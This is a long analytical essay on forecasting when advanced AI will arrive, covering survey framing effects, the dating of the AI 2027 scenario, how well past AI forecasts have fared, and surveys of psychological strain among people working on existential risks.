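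Occupations are made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation. Full automation should therefore become possible no later than HLMI. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) put the two questions to different participants, so nobody had to reconcile the answers. People may think of benchmarks when they read "every task" and of a judge or a nurse when they read "every occupation".

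*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists the 69-year gap among the framing effects that limit expert surveys. Framing effects are changes in people's answers caused by how a question is asked. The review understates how strange the gap is, because it describes HLMI as the ability to do most professions as well as a typical person, which is a much easier milestone than the one in the survey.

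The surveys also asked for dates in two ways. According to AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, half the respondents estimated the probability that AI would reach a milestone by given years. The other half were given probabilities, such as 50%, and named the year by which the milestone would be that likely. Someone with a settled probability distribution should give answers that fit the same curve either way. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) noted that the two wordings had seemed to produce different forecasts in 2016, but that nobody had tested the difference statistically. It also noted that it was unclear which wording was more accurate.

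None of this proves anchoring. An anchoring experiment changes only a number, whereas the HLMI and occupation questions are worded differently. Respondents may have had two different events in mind, even though the definitions look similar.

The comparison between fixed years and fixed probabilities is harder to interpret, because one group sees years in the question and the other doesn't. In Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik's *The Effects of Request Formats on Judgment-based Effort Estimation*, software professionals gave much lower estimates when asked how much they could finish in a given number of hours than when asked how many hours a job would take. Two further studies suggested that this was a kind of anchoring. The years in an AI survey might anchor answers in the same way. AI Impacts could test this by asking one group about 5, 10 and 20 years from now and another about 20, 40 and 80. If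 the groups gave different probabilities for 20 years, the other years would be the likely cause.

Until then, the surveys are better evidence that experts have no settled date in mind than that they have anchored on one. AI Impacts' suggested summary reflects this by combining both wordings and both milestones into a 20% chance of full automation becoming feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

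### Why *AI 2027* was set in 2027

*AI 2027* kept a year chosen early in the project, even after the team had changed their minds. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said that he wrote the first draft in early 2024, more than a year before publication. Its timeline roughly matched lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI when they began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was about 2031.

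They were open about this. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging, gave the scenario the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated" when he announced it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He said 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction, the single most likely year, and that changing it would have been annoying. Others on the team, including Alexander, had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. He suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", in which AI arrives sooner than in about 80% of the futures they could imagine.

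The scenario seems to have kept its 2027 date more because of the work of rewriting it than because of anchoring. Lifland said that moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a great deal of work, and that the formal timelines forecast came too late to change much. Kokotajlo's median moved away from 2027 even though he spent months writing about that year. It might have moved further if he had been writing about another year, but nothing in their account suggests this.

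A reader commenting on Toby Ord's 2026 essay on timelines complained that choosing the most likely year "feels a bit disingenuous". He thought 2029 or 2030 was the obvious choice, given medians of 2028 and 2031. He expected that if 2027 passed quietly, the public would dismiss the authors and miss their point.

One author replied that the mode is a fair choice as long as it falls between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors say what they are doing. He said the scenario was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view, and the others thought 2027 plausible enough to join in. He had also given some weight to telling people that things could get crazy very soon, but he wasn't sure this had been decisive. Another commenter compared the scenario to a work plan. Someone may expect a project to take six months but list only four months of steps, because the other two months are for delays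 they can't predict. The reader answered that in that case 2027 was the date if everything went faster than expected.

Both sides have a point. A story has to be set at some time, and one set around the median year would have needed invented delays. But many people see a title but never the explanation under it, and even the explanation often failed to prevent misunderstanding. Lifland recalled that the website first showed results based on his parameters, and that journalists attributed them to Kokotajlo although the graphs were labelled otherwise.

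Evidence that readers or forecasters moved towards 2027 in particular is hard to find. Lifland's impression was that many people updated in the right direction, towards thinking that AGI could come quickly, while some focused on exactly 2027 or were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the authors' median. This is one author's recollection of the response to his own work. Metaculus's date for AGI moved later during 2025, the year of publication, whereas a strong anchor would have moved it earlier. Other news could have hidden a small effect.

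A shift in readers' forecasts toward 2027 would be hard to interpret, because it could come from anchoring or from deliberately giving weight to the authors' view. Suppose a reader with a median of 2045 gives their view a quarter of the weight. If she mistakes the title for their median, she moves to about the middle of 2040. If she uses Lifland's actual median, she moves to the middle of 2041, a difference of only a year. If 2027 anchored her as strongly as the client's figure anchored the software professionals, she would move about halfway, to 2036. An experimenter could separate anchoring from deliberate updating by giving readers the same scenario dated either 2027 or 2032, telling all of them that a coin toss had decided the date, and asking for their medians. Since the date would carry no information, any difference between the groups would be bias.

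### One distribution, several dates

Ord's essay gave two reasons for holding broad timelines instead of short or long ones. First, well-informed people disagree so much that a narrow forecast requires assuming you see more clearly than your peers, when about half the time they see more clearly than you. Second, many of those people, including the ones best known for predicting an early date, have very broad distributions.

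His main example was Kokotajlo. The distribution he used was for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It peaks in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of such AI arriving by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord divided this by American presidential terms:

| When such AI arrives | Kokotajlo's probability |
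|---|---|
| Current term | 28% |
| Next term | 35% |
| The term after that | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

The next term is the most likely time for AI to arrive, but there is a 65% chance that it will arrive at another time. Someone who planned only for that term would be unprepared if AI came in 2028, and would have missed the chance to start slow projects if it came in 2040. Kokotajlo's group has since moved its forecasts earlier, which changes the percentages but not the reason for planning across several terms.

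Ord himself forecast when AI would be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and be powerful enough to take over the world if its goals were wrong. His median was 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He thought that people who seem to disagree about timelines are often describing different parts of similar distributions. One person may say that AI could transform the world within a few years and another that it will more likely take ten or twenty, but Ord believed both claims.

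Ord also warned against treating uncertainty as permission to pick whichever credible date suits you, which he feared government ministers would do with AI. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year still has to plan for an eruption, even though it probably won't happen.

Ord's argument from disagreement is weaker than his argument about planning. It relies on treating the other forecasters as peers, and Greenblatt replied that deferring to other experts didn't lengthen his own timelines by much. Greenblatt usually states probabilities close to what he would believe without deferring to anyone, because he wants to avoid "deference cascades". If three forecasters independently arrive at 2028, 2034 and 2046, and each moves halfway to their average of 2036, they will publish 2032, 2035 and 2041. The range shrinks from 18 years to 9 without any new evidence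 about AI, and a newcomer who relies on the published dates will think the experts agree more than they do. Ord's advice to respect disagreement works only if people can see how much forecasters disagreed before deferring to one another.

Broad distributions are also hard to explain. A reader of the essay said that when he tells friends AI's arrival "could well be between 2030 and 2040", they find the answer vague and unhelpful. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out AI arriving before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. Another commenter proposed giving the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, as American universities do for admission test scores. The first reader thought three numbers would confuse more than 90% of people.

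### Which date to put in the headline

*AI Risk timelines* (2026), a post on a forum for effective altruists, argues that the headline figure for AI timelines should be the year by which there is a 10% chance of AGI, and that campaigners should treat that year as their deadline for a treaty banning superintelligent AI. Its author used a page that combines public forecasts, which gave about a 10% chance of AGI before 2027. He therefore declared an emergency in 2026, while accepting that other forecasts would put the date at 2027. Borrowing an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, he argued that people would do far more than they are doing now if there were a 10% chance of aliens landing this year.

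An early percentile makes sense as a deadline when being late is much worse than being early, as with flood defences, but no single percentile suits every decision. Under the rule for bets on an early date, which weighs the possible loss against the possible gain, a threshold of 10% is right for a policy whose possible gain is nine times its possible loss. A treaty or spending on security might meet that condition, but leaving a degree unfinished might not.

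Commenters disputed the forecasts behind the number. One noted that the Metaculus question on "weak" AGI sets four tests: a form of the Turing test, a language puzzle, school mathematics and the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The commenter argued that a company could train a system to pass them without making it dangerous. The author answered that the question requires a single unified system, which would have to be general enough to do much else. Another commenter put the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 below 1 in 10,000. The early tail of a forecast is especially sensitive to disputes like these, since a loose definition may raise the chance of AGI by a given early year by several percentage points, for example from 5% to 10%.

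A 10% headline would also worsen a problem that worried Ord. He thought most people treat a named year as the point after which they can complain that nothing has happened. A well-calibrated forecaster who announces the year by which she gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving will see that year pass without AGI nine times out of ten. Those outcomes will be consistent with her forecasts, but few people will remember the percentage.

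Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, would prefer to talk much less about dates of any kind. She argued that timelines are a poor way to persuade the public or elites, because they create "a sense of panic" and lead people to quibble with the forecast instead of facing the evidence. She also thinks that most changes to a timeline shouldn't change what anyone does, and that people who alter their strategy whenever a new model comes out have probably chosen a fragile one.

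She had also seen people make the mistake of abandoning projects that might work but wouldn't peak until 2029, then spending months looking for something faster that was also worse. They acted as if work finished after their median date wouldn't count.

The mistake in Elmore's example is treating a median as a deadline, not misjudging a probability. Someone with a median of 2030 thinks there is an even chance that AI will arrive later, so a project that delivers all its benefit in early 2031 keeps nearly half its expected value. If she treats 2030 as a deadline, she counts the project as worthless. Ord once made a milder form of this mistake. After finishing his first book on existential risk, he thought there wasn't time to write another. But a book takes about five years to have an effect, and he put the chance of transformative AI arriving within five years at about one in five, so a second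 book would have kept about 80% of its expected value.

Elmore has a stake in this argument, since she considers a pause in AI development good policy on almost any timeline. One commenter agreed that people plan too much around a median year but thought better forecasts would improve important decisions. He said forecasting work had drawn governments' attention to AI despite their many other problems. In his experience, a specific forecast only sometimes causes panic, and it can help people who have concluded that nothing can be done. He added that the formal models sometimes imply longer timelines than people hear at AI companies and Bay Area house parties, so a published date could calm someone in those circles.

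## How forecasts of AI progress have fared

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI by 2030 yet, but people with short timelines have also predicted benchmark scores, company revenues and public opinion, and many of those predictions can now be checked. If urgency harms judgement, the harm might show in how accurate they were. Most research on what makes forecasters accurate has studied forecasts about world politics, where questions resolve within months.

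### Habits of accurate forecasters

Between 2011 and 2015, a US intelligence research agency ran a forecasting tournament among university teams. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, had volunteers estimate the chances of events such as a North Korean nuclear test or the fall of a prime minister. Questions stayed open for about three months on average, and volunteers could revise their estimates until then. The project measured accuracy with Brier scores, which added the squared errors for "yes" and "no". These scores run from 0 (best) to 2, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.5.

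*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment that randomly assigned volunteers to different ways of working. Some took a 45-minute course that taught them to check how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Some worked in online teams, where they could share news and criticise each other's reasoning. Both the course and the teams improved accuracy. In the second year, forecasts from a question's last week scored 0.26 for untrained people working alone and 0.16 for untrained people in teams (lower scores are better). Training and teamwork still helped after the researchers accounted for how early and how often people forecast.

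Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 of the tournament's volunteers and found that those who spent longer on a question before answering tended to have better (lower) Brier scores, with a correlation of −0.30. The tournament can't show directly how hurry affects forecasts, because the experimenters didn't give any group less time than another and the volunteers chose how long to spend. Those in teams took longer, and people who enjoyed the work probably did too. When the researchers allowed for teamwork, training, ability and other habits, the standardised weight on time spent shrank to −0.13.

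The same volunteers filled in a questionnaire on need for closure, the wish for a definite answer that Kruglanski and Freund's experiments made prominent. Their scores were almost unrelated to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.03. The questionnaire was not very reliable, and it measured a lasting trait, whereas the experiments created time pressure. The result therefore doesn't contradict the laboratory work, but it doesn't support extending that work to forecasting either.

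*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) examined how 515 of the project's forecasters revised their forecasts. On average, they made two forecasts per question and moved by 20 percentage points when they revised. Superforecasters, the project's name for the top 2% each season, made about five forecasts per question and moved by 11 points. Forecasters who made frequent, small revisions tended to score better. In the researchers' model, an otherwise typical forecaster scores 0.33 if she moves by 10 points at a time and 0.39 if she moves by 31 (lower is better).

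People who made small revisions mostly had better first forecasts, so they had less to correct. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the scores as if everyone's revisions had been 20–30% larger, the scores improved by about 0.3%, so the results don't support advising forecasters to make smaller revisions. People who revised frequently started no better than anyone else but improved as a question went on.

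Someone alarmed about AI may follow the news every day and revise her forecasts often, which should make them more accurate, but she may also think less about each revision, which might make them less accurate.

### A survey of people who expected AI soon

The closest thing to a test on AI forecasters is a survey in which the AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, invited people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field, analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

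The 421 respondents came mostly through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. About three-quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and 90% by 2040. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to something as bad as human extinction. The respondents resemble AI researchers and forecasters much more closely than students rating pesticides do.

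| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
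| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

These respondents' forecasts were close on two benchmarks, too low on Cybench and OSWorld, and far too low on revenue. If alarm had simply made them expect too much of AI, their forecasts should have been too high on every measure. On Cybench, some respondents had assumed that companies would hesitate to publish results that made their models look dangerous.

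The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, but faults in the test may explain part of the miss. Epoch AI doubted this, having estimated the error rate at 5–10%. Then in February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, The Decoder reported. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved all the others in the 500-problem benchmark would score about 84%, unless it had seen the expected answers in training. The median forecast was higher, at 88%.

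The forecast of public concern was about three times too high. This is the error one would most expect from alarmed people, who might assume that others will soon share their alarm. A few respondents did predict a surge of public attention because of lost jobs and worries about safety. But Epoch AI's analyst suspected that most respondents had picked a round number, such as 1% or 2%, without thinking hard about it.

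The largest error was in the revenue forecast, partly because the survey's organisers gave respondents an outdated starting figure. They put revenue at $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI part of that figure dated from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow by a factor of 3.4. The same growth from the correct starting figure would have given about $21.8 billion and reduced the error by about 40%. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose by a factor of nearly 4.8.

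Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, though fewer than half did so. For six of the seven questions in the table, between 70% and 87% of the ranges contained the result, but for revenue only 58% did. Those who gave ranges were not severely overconfident about the next twelve months, at least on benchmarks.

Respondents did worse on a set of questions about OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. On the tournament's scale, those medians score about 0.52, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to conclude much. Many respondents had argued that models would struggle to invent new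 kinds of threat. Respondents also wrongly expected that models wouldn't give beginners useful help with known threats, which was another way to reach the higher rating.

While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual score, and the median afterwards was about 10% above it. Forecasters seem to have overreacted a little, but their error was still a third of what it had been, so refusing to update for fear of overreacting would have left them less accurate.

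### Did the shorter timelines go with worse forecasts?

People who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Epoch AI reports an average accuracy score on the five benchmarks of −0.014 for the group expecting HLMI by 2030 and +0.059 for the others. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. A t-test gave a p-value of 0.39, so if the groups were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 39% of the time.

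So the survey found no clear sign that short timelines are associated with poor forecasting, but it could easily have missed a real association. The p-value implies a standard error of about 0.085, so the true advantage of the longer-timeline group could be anywhere from about −0.09 to 0.24. If the two groups were of similar size, individual scores had a standard deviation of about 0.8, so the top of that range is roughly 0.3 standard deviations. The Good Judgment Project's training, which researchers consider a success, was associated with an improvement of about 0.35. The survey's results are therefore compatible with an impairment nearly as large as the benefit of that training.

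The groups were also very similar. About four in five of those with "longer" timelines still expected HLMI by 2040, so the comparison is mostly between people who said 2029 and people who said 2034. Most respondents in both groups combined thought the technology might be catastrophic, and nobody asked them how frightened or rushed they felt. If urgency had impaired everyone in the sample equally, the two groups would have scored the same.

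Another problem is that everyone forecast the same year. Higher forecasts did better on Cybench and OSWorld, and lower ones did better on SWE-bench Verified. If all five benchmarks had moved like Cybench, people with short timelines would probably have made the more accurate forecasts without having reasoned any better. The t-test allows for chance in who answered the survey but not in how 2025 turned out. The researchers would need forecasts for several years, including one in which progress was slower than expected, because a larger sample from the same year wouldn't fix this.

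### People who expected less

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which began in 2022, included a wider range of opinion. In it, 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast threats from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* reports the probabilities the two groups gave to four AI outcomes that later occurred.

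| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters made the larger errors. Judging by one question, the superforecasters also had longer timelines. They gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while the specialists gave 9%.

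These four results favour trusting the specialists over the superforecasters on AI, but by odds of only about 3 to 1. The specialists gave each outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying those ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 if the outcomes were independent. They weren't, because language models improved faster than most people expected, and that raised all four results. The 3 to 1 figure counts that surprise only once.

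Across all 38 questions, the specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The participants also overestimated progress in some technologies. The median specialist expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. Anyone who attributes the AI errors to a general dislike of dramatic forecasts would have to explain these overestimates.

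The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations near zero between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-term risks. Accurate people held much the same range of opinions about those risks as inaccurate people did. Past accuracy is evidence of skill, since the best and worst forecasters after 25 questions in the Good Judgment Project were still about half a standard deviation apart over the rest of the two years. But that skill doesn't necessarily mean they can tell who is right about 2100.

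The tournament also suggests an easy way to protect against individual bias. Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which is much larger than any effect of short timelines consistent with the survey's results. This works well when people err in different directions. If a whole community shares an anxiety or reads the same few blogs, its members may err in the same direction, and taking the median won't remove the error.

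The institute's later findings are similar to those from its tournament. In a 2026 report on the future of AI research, the institute said recent benchmark results suggested that the median member of its expert panel was substantially underestimating progress. The panel's median year for AGI is 2050. Its low benchmark forecasts make that date look less reliable, though they don't show how much earlier it should be.

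### *AI 2027* against events

The scenario *AI 2027* includes many numerical predictions so that people can check them. AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) and judged that, overall, the quantities it had forecast were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace.

The scenario's year of rapid change runs from January to December 2027, or from 21 to about 33 months after its publication in April 2025. Dividing both figures by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, which moves the period to late 2027 through mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so their adjusted estimate was mid-2028 to mid-2030.

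The individual predictions behind the 65% varied widely in accuracy. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, a little above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, rather than in June as predicted. The scenario's fictional leading company was three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the authors thought the real gap between the leading American companies was two months at most.

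The overall result also depends on the method of averaging. If each of the 15 predictions counts equally, the median pace is 84%. The authors averaged by category instead because seven of the predictions concerned computing power, which would otherwise dominate. That is a sensible reason, and it lowered their score. Still, they were assessing their own predictions, and an independent assessor could defend any result from about 58% to 84% using the same figures.

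The lowest score, a pace of 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. A review of the scenario on the website Second Thoughts at first took this to mean that the speed-up was only 17% of what the authors had predicted. Kokotajlo replied that most of the shortfall came from overestimating the starting point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the authors thought AI was multiplying the speed of research by 1.3 in early 2025 and expected 1.6 a year later, but the multiplier actually rose from 1.05 to 1.35. The rise of 0.3 matches their prediction, but measured from their starting estimate of 1.3, the gain is only 0.05, or 17% of the expected amount.

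The AI Digest made the same type of error when it used an outdated revenue figure. In both cases people were wrong about the present as well as the future. One error made forecasts too low and the other made them too high, so the errors don't suggest a common bias towards haste or alarm. But they suggest that checking starting figures might be a good use of a forecaster's limited time.

The scenario later did better on some measures. In the same discussion at Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo said that the companies' revenue had exceeded the scenario's prediction, and Lifland said that valuations, which had been at 44% of the predicted pace in February, were now about on trend. Results since then have remained mixed. The scenario has the leading company reaching $55 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and Reuters reported in August, citing a source, that Anthropic had passed $65 billion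 by the end of July. But the scenario also has the leading company valued at $2.5 trillion, and Bloomberg reported in September that OpenAI was seeking funding at about $1.4 trillion.

The scenario predicts a research speed-up of 1.9 times by the end of 2026. METR's autumn estimate for Anthropic was about 2, with a range of 1.3 to 3. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, and the range is wide enough that the prediction could still be clearly wrong. But this prediction, which looked the worst in February, no longer looks bad. Whether the authors seem far too hasty or nearly right depends on whether they are judged only on the February marks or only on the autumn estimate.

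### Medians that moved in both directions

The forecasters behind *AI 2027* have moved their timelines in both directions, although sceptics sometimes accuse people with short timelines of moving the date back each year. Their timelines lengthened over 2025. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo then moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. An Automated Coder is AI good enough that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Timelines became slightly shorter again in the next update, which the AI Futures Project published late because it was rushing to finish other work. A larger move, to 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher, followed in November.

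Ideally, a forecaster's revisions move in both directions. If she can tell that her next revision will be towards a later date, she should make it now. A long run of revisions in the same direction suggests that she is responding to the evidence too slowly, or protecting an old view. These forecasters' revisions don't show that pattern over the whole period, although all their revisions in 2026 were towards earlier dates.

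But frequent reversals can be a sign of overreaction. Atanasov and colleagues tested for this using a method that Augenblick and Rabin proposed in 2017. If p is the probability a forecaster gives an event, her uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero when she is sure. If she handles evidence correctly, the squares of her changes in p should add up, on average, to the fall in her uncertainty. A larger total suggests overreaction. For example, a forecaster who goes from 50% to 80%, back to 50%, up to 80% and back to 50% makes four changes of 0.3. Their squares add up to 0.36, but her uncertainty has not fallen, because it is 0.25 at both the beginning and the end.

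One such episode could be bad luck, since evidence sometimes points first one way and then the other, but the same pattern on many questions would be strong evidence of overreaction. This test suits timelines unusually well because researchers can run it without waiting to see whether AGI arrives. They would need forecasters to give a probability for the same event every month or quarter. They could not use a series of medians for different milestones from a group that also changes its model. With suitable data, they could check whether forecasts become more volatile when forecasters report feeling more alarmed.

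Some of the movement in forecasts may come from forecasters reconsidering their views. In the LessWrong discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one commenter first placed their views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After working through the numbers more carefully, the commenter moved to slightly longer timelines, close to Lifland's on two milestones, and remarked that these views "aren't that stable on reflection". If reconsideration can shift a timeline without new evidence, small differences between calm and anxious forecasters will be hard to detect.

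### Bold predictions that failed, and some that didn't

Public predictions have a worse record than survey forecasts. Jessica Taylor, whose 2019 essay accused the field of a bias towards short timelines, now collects and grades such predictions. Her *2025 in AI predictions* covers 12 predictions that came due by the end of 2025. She marked one as correct and one as partly correct. Of the other ten, nine overestimated AI and one underestimated it.

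Several of the nine predictions concerned AGI or something close to it. In 2024 the programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems as well as he could. Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Taylor marked Musk's prediction mostly false and the other two false. Gary Marcus made the correct prediction, that no single system would manage more than four of a list of tasks he had agreed with another researcher. The underestimate was Taylor's own prediction about a word puzzle.

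These failures are weaker evidence against short timelines than they look. Taylor called her collection a convenience sample and noted that people who make striking predictions about the next year are more likely to expect impressive AI. One failure also doesn't refute the 60% forecast. The collection does show that some confident people set dates that were much too early, and that a clear definition, like Taelin's, makes such errors easy to recognise.

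Predictions for 2026 have done better so far, though few have come due. Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher, predicted that models would be able to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by the middle of the year. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, could complete tasks that take a skilled person about 12 hours. But METR's measure requires success only half the time, so whether he was right depends on how reliable a day's work has to be. The forecaster Peter Wildeford thought it very likely that a data centre drawing a full gigawatt would be running by mid-2026. In September the largest in Epoch AI's ranking was at about 946 megawatts, so he was narrowly wrong.

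Anthropic made the most prominent prediction that is still open. It said in 2025 that it expected powerful AI, with abilities matching those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at around 6%. The post gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but said it would have been better if it were more precise and included intermediate predictions. Redwood's forecast can be given a Brier score, but Anthropic's can't because it didn't state a probability. Redwood's low estimate also shows that people who take short timelines seriously don't accept every early date.

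### Marking a timeline before its date

Most of these results concern benchmarks and revenue, and people can agree about those while disagreeing about AGI. Epoch AI noted that this accounts for much of the difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades. Erdil's timelines don't depend on slow benchmark progress, because he thinks benchmarks are weaker evidence of how close AGI is than Lifland does.

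Suppose one theory predicts AGI in 2029 and another predicts it in 2050. Under the first, a certain benchmark has a 60% chance of passing 80% this year, and under the second, it has a 50% chance. If the benchmark passes, the odds of the earlier date relative to the later one rise by a factor of only 1.2. Ten independent successes of this kind would raise them by a factor of about 6. But benchmark scores tend to rise together, so ten successes may be little more informative than two or three independent ones.

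A reader of the review at Second Thoughts made the same point about *AI 2027*. He saw it as two stories, one in which AI improves steadily until early 2027 and another in which it suddenly takes over most office work. If the first turns out to be right, that doesn't make the second true. According to the review, the rival views would differ little in their predictions until very capable AI arrived. Lifland expected plenty of evidence before then, but he thought it would need careful interpretation and worried that people wouldn't change their minds.

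How accurate the forecasts look also depends on the period chosen. In February 2026, a critic could point to the failed predictions of AGI, the 65% mark and the authors' own move to later dates. By the autumn, Todd could show that most forecasters had expected too little. Neither period is enough to tell whether people with short timelines reason well, because a forecaster who always expects fast progress will look wise or foolish depending on how fast progress was that year.

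Graders can make it harder to choose a verdict after the fact by writing down in advance what evidence would reverse it. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does this for each of its verdicts on the main predictions of a well-known 2024 essay that forecast AGI by 2027. It rates three predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and one, that freely available models would fade, as clearly wrong.

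## What researchers report about their own state of mind

The AI Digest didn't ask its respondents how they felt, but other surveys have asked about distress, and several people have written about their own. These accounts are good evidence that distress occurs and of what it feels like. Researchers would need a representative sample to learn how common it is, and would have to test people's reasoning as well as their mood to learn whether it leads to mistakes.

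### Surveys of strain

Rodriguez (2026) interviewed Spencer Greenberg, founder of ClearerThinking.org, about the psychological toll of working on threats to humanity's survival, for the podcast of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Greenberg's team had surveyed 80 people who worked on such threats, on factory farming or on other neglected global problems.

The median respondent reported six psychological problems. The most common was difficulty switching off from work (68%), followed by imposter syndrome (60%), burnout (59%), guilt (56%) and anxiety or worry (54%). Fewer reported loneliness (32%), hopelessness or depression (29%) or fear of death (22%). Few seemed to have a clinical disorder. Most were still functioning but found it hard to rest, stay motivated and keep work within limits. Just over half (52%) said their problems had at least moderately reduced their effectiveness,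 and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

With only 80 respondents, sampling error alone means the true figure for reduced effectiveness could be anywhere between about 41% and 63%. Self-selection could matter more, because people who are struggling have more reason to answer a survey about struggling. If they were twice as likely to answer as everyone else, a true rate of 35% would appear as 52%. The survey also combined people worried about AI with people worried about farm animals, who have no reason to feel pressure from a 2028 deadline.

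"Effectiveness" also covers more than judgement. A respondent who gets less done because she sleeps badly would have said yes, even if her conclusions were as sound as ever. Output is also the measure in a rough estimate, made by the AI model Claude Fable 5, that mental health problems reduce the AI safety field's output by 6–7%, with an 80% range of about 3% to 13%. The person who asked for the estimate had only skimmed the working. Rethink Wellbeing, which runs peer-support groups based on cognitive behavioural therapy, launched a 2026 survey of effective altruists that covers wellbeing and productivity together. Its operations lead says that earlier participants in its groups may have gained four to eight productive hours a week, but this is a provider's assessment of its own programme, and it measures productive time rather than judgement.

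People also disagree about what causes the strain. When Greenberg's figures circulated on a forum for effective altruists, one commenter compared them with figures from universities. In a survey of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers by the journal *Nature*, 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. A pooled analysis of nine studies of PhD students found clinically significant symptoms of depression in 24%. The questions differ too much for a close comparison, but postdocs seem to be similarly distressed without expecting a global catastrophe. The commenter suspected that people in AI safety attribute their distress to the importance of their work partly because this explanation is flattering.

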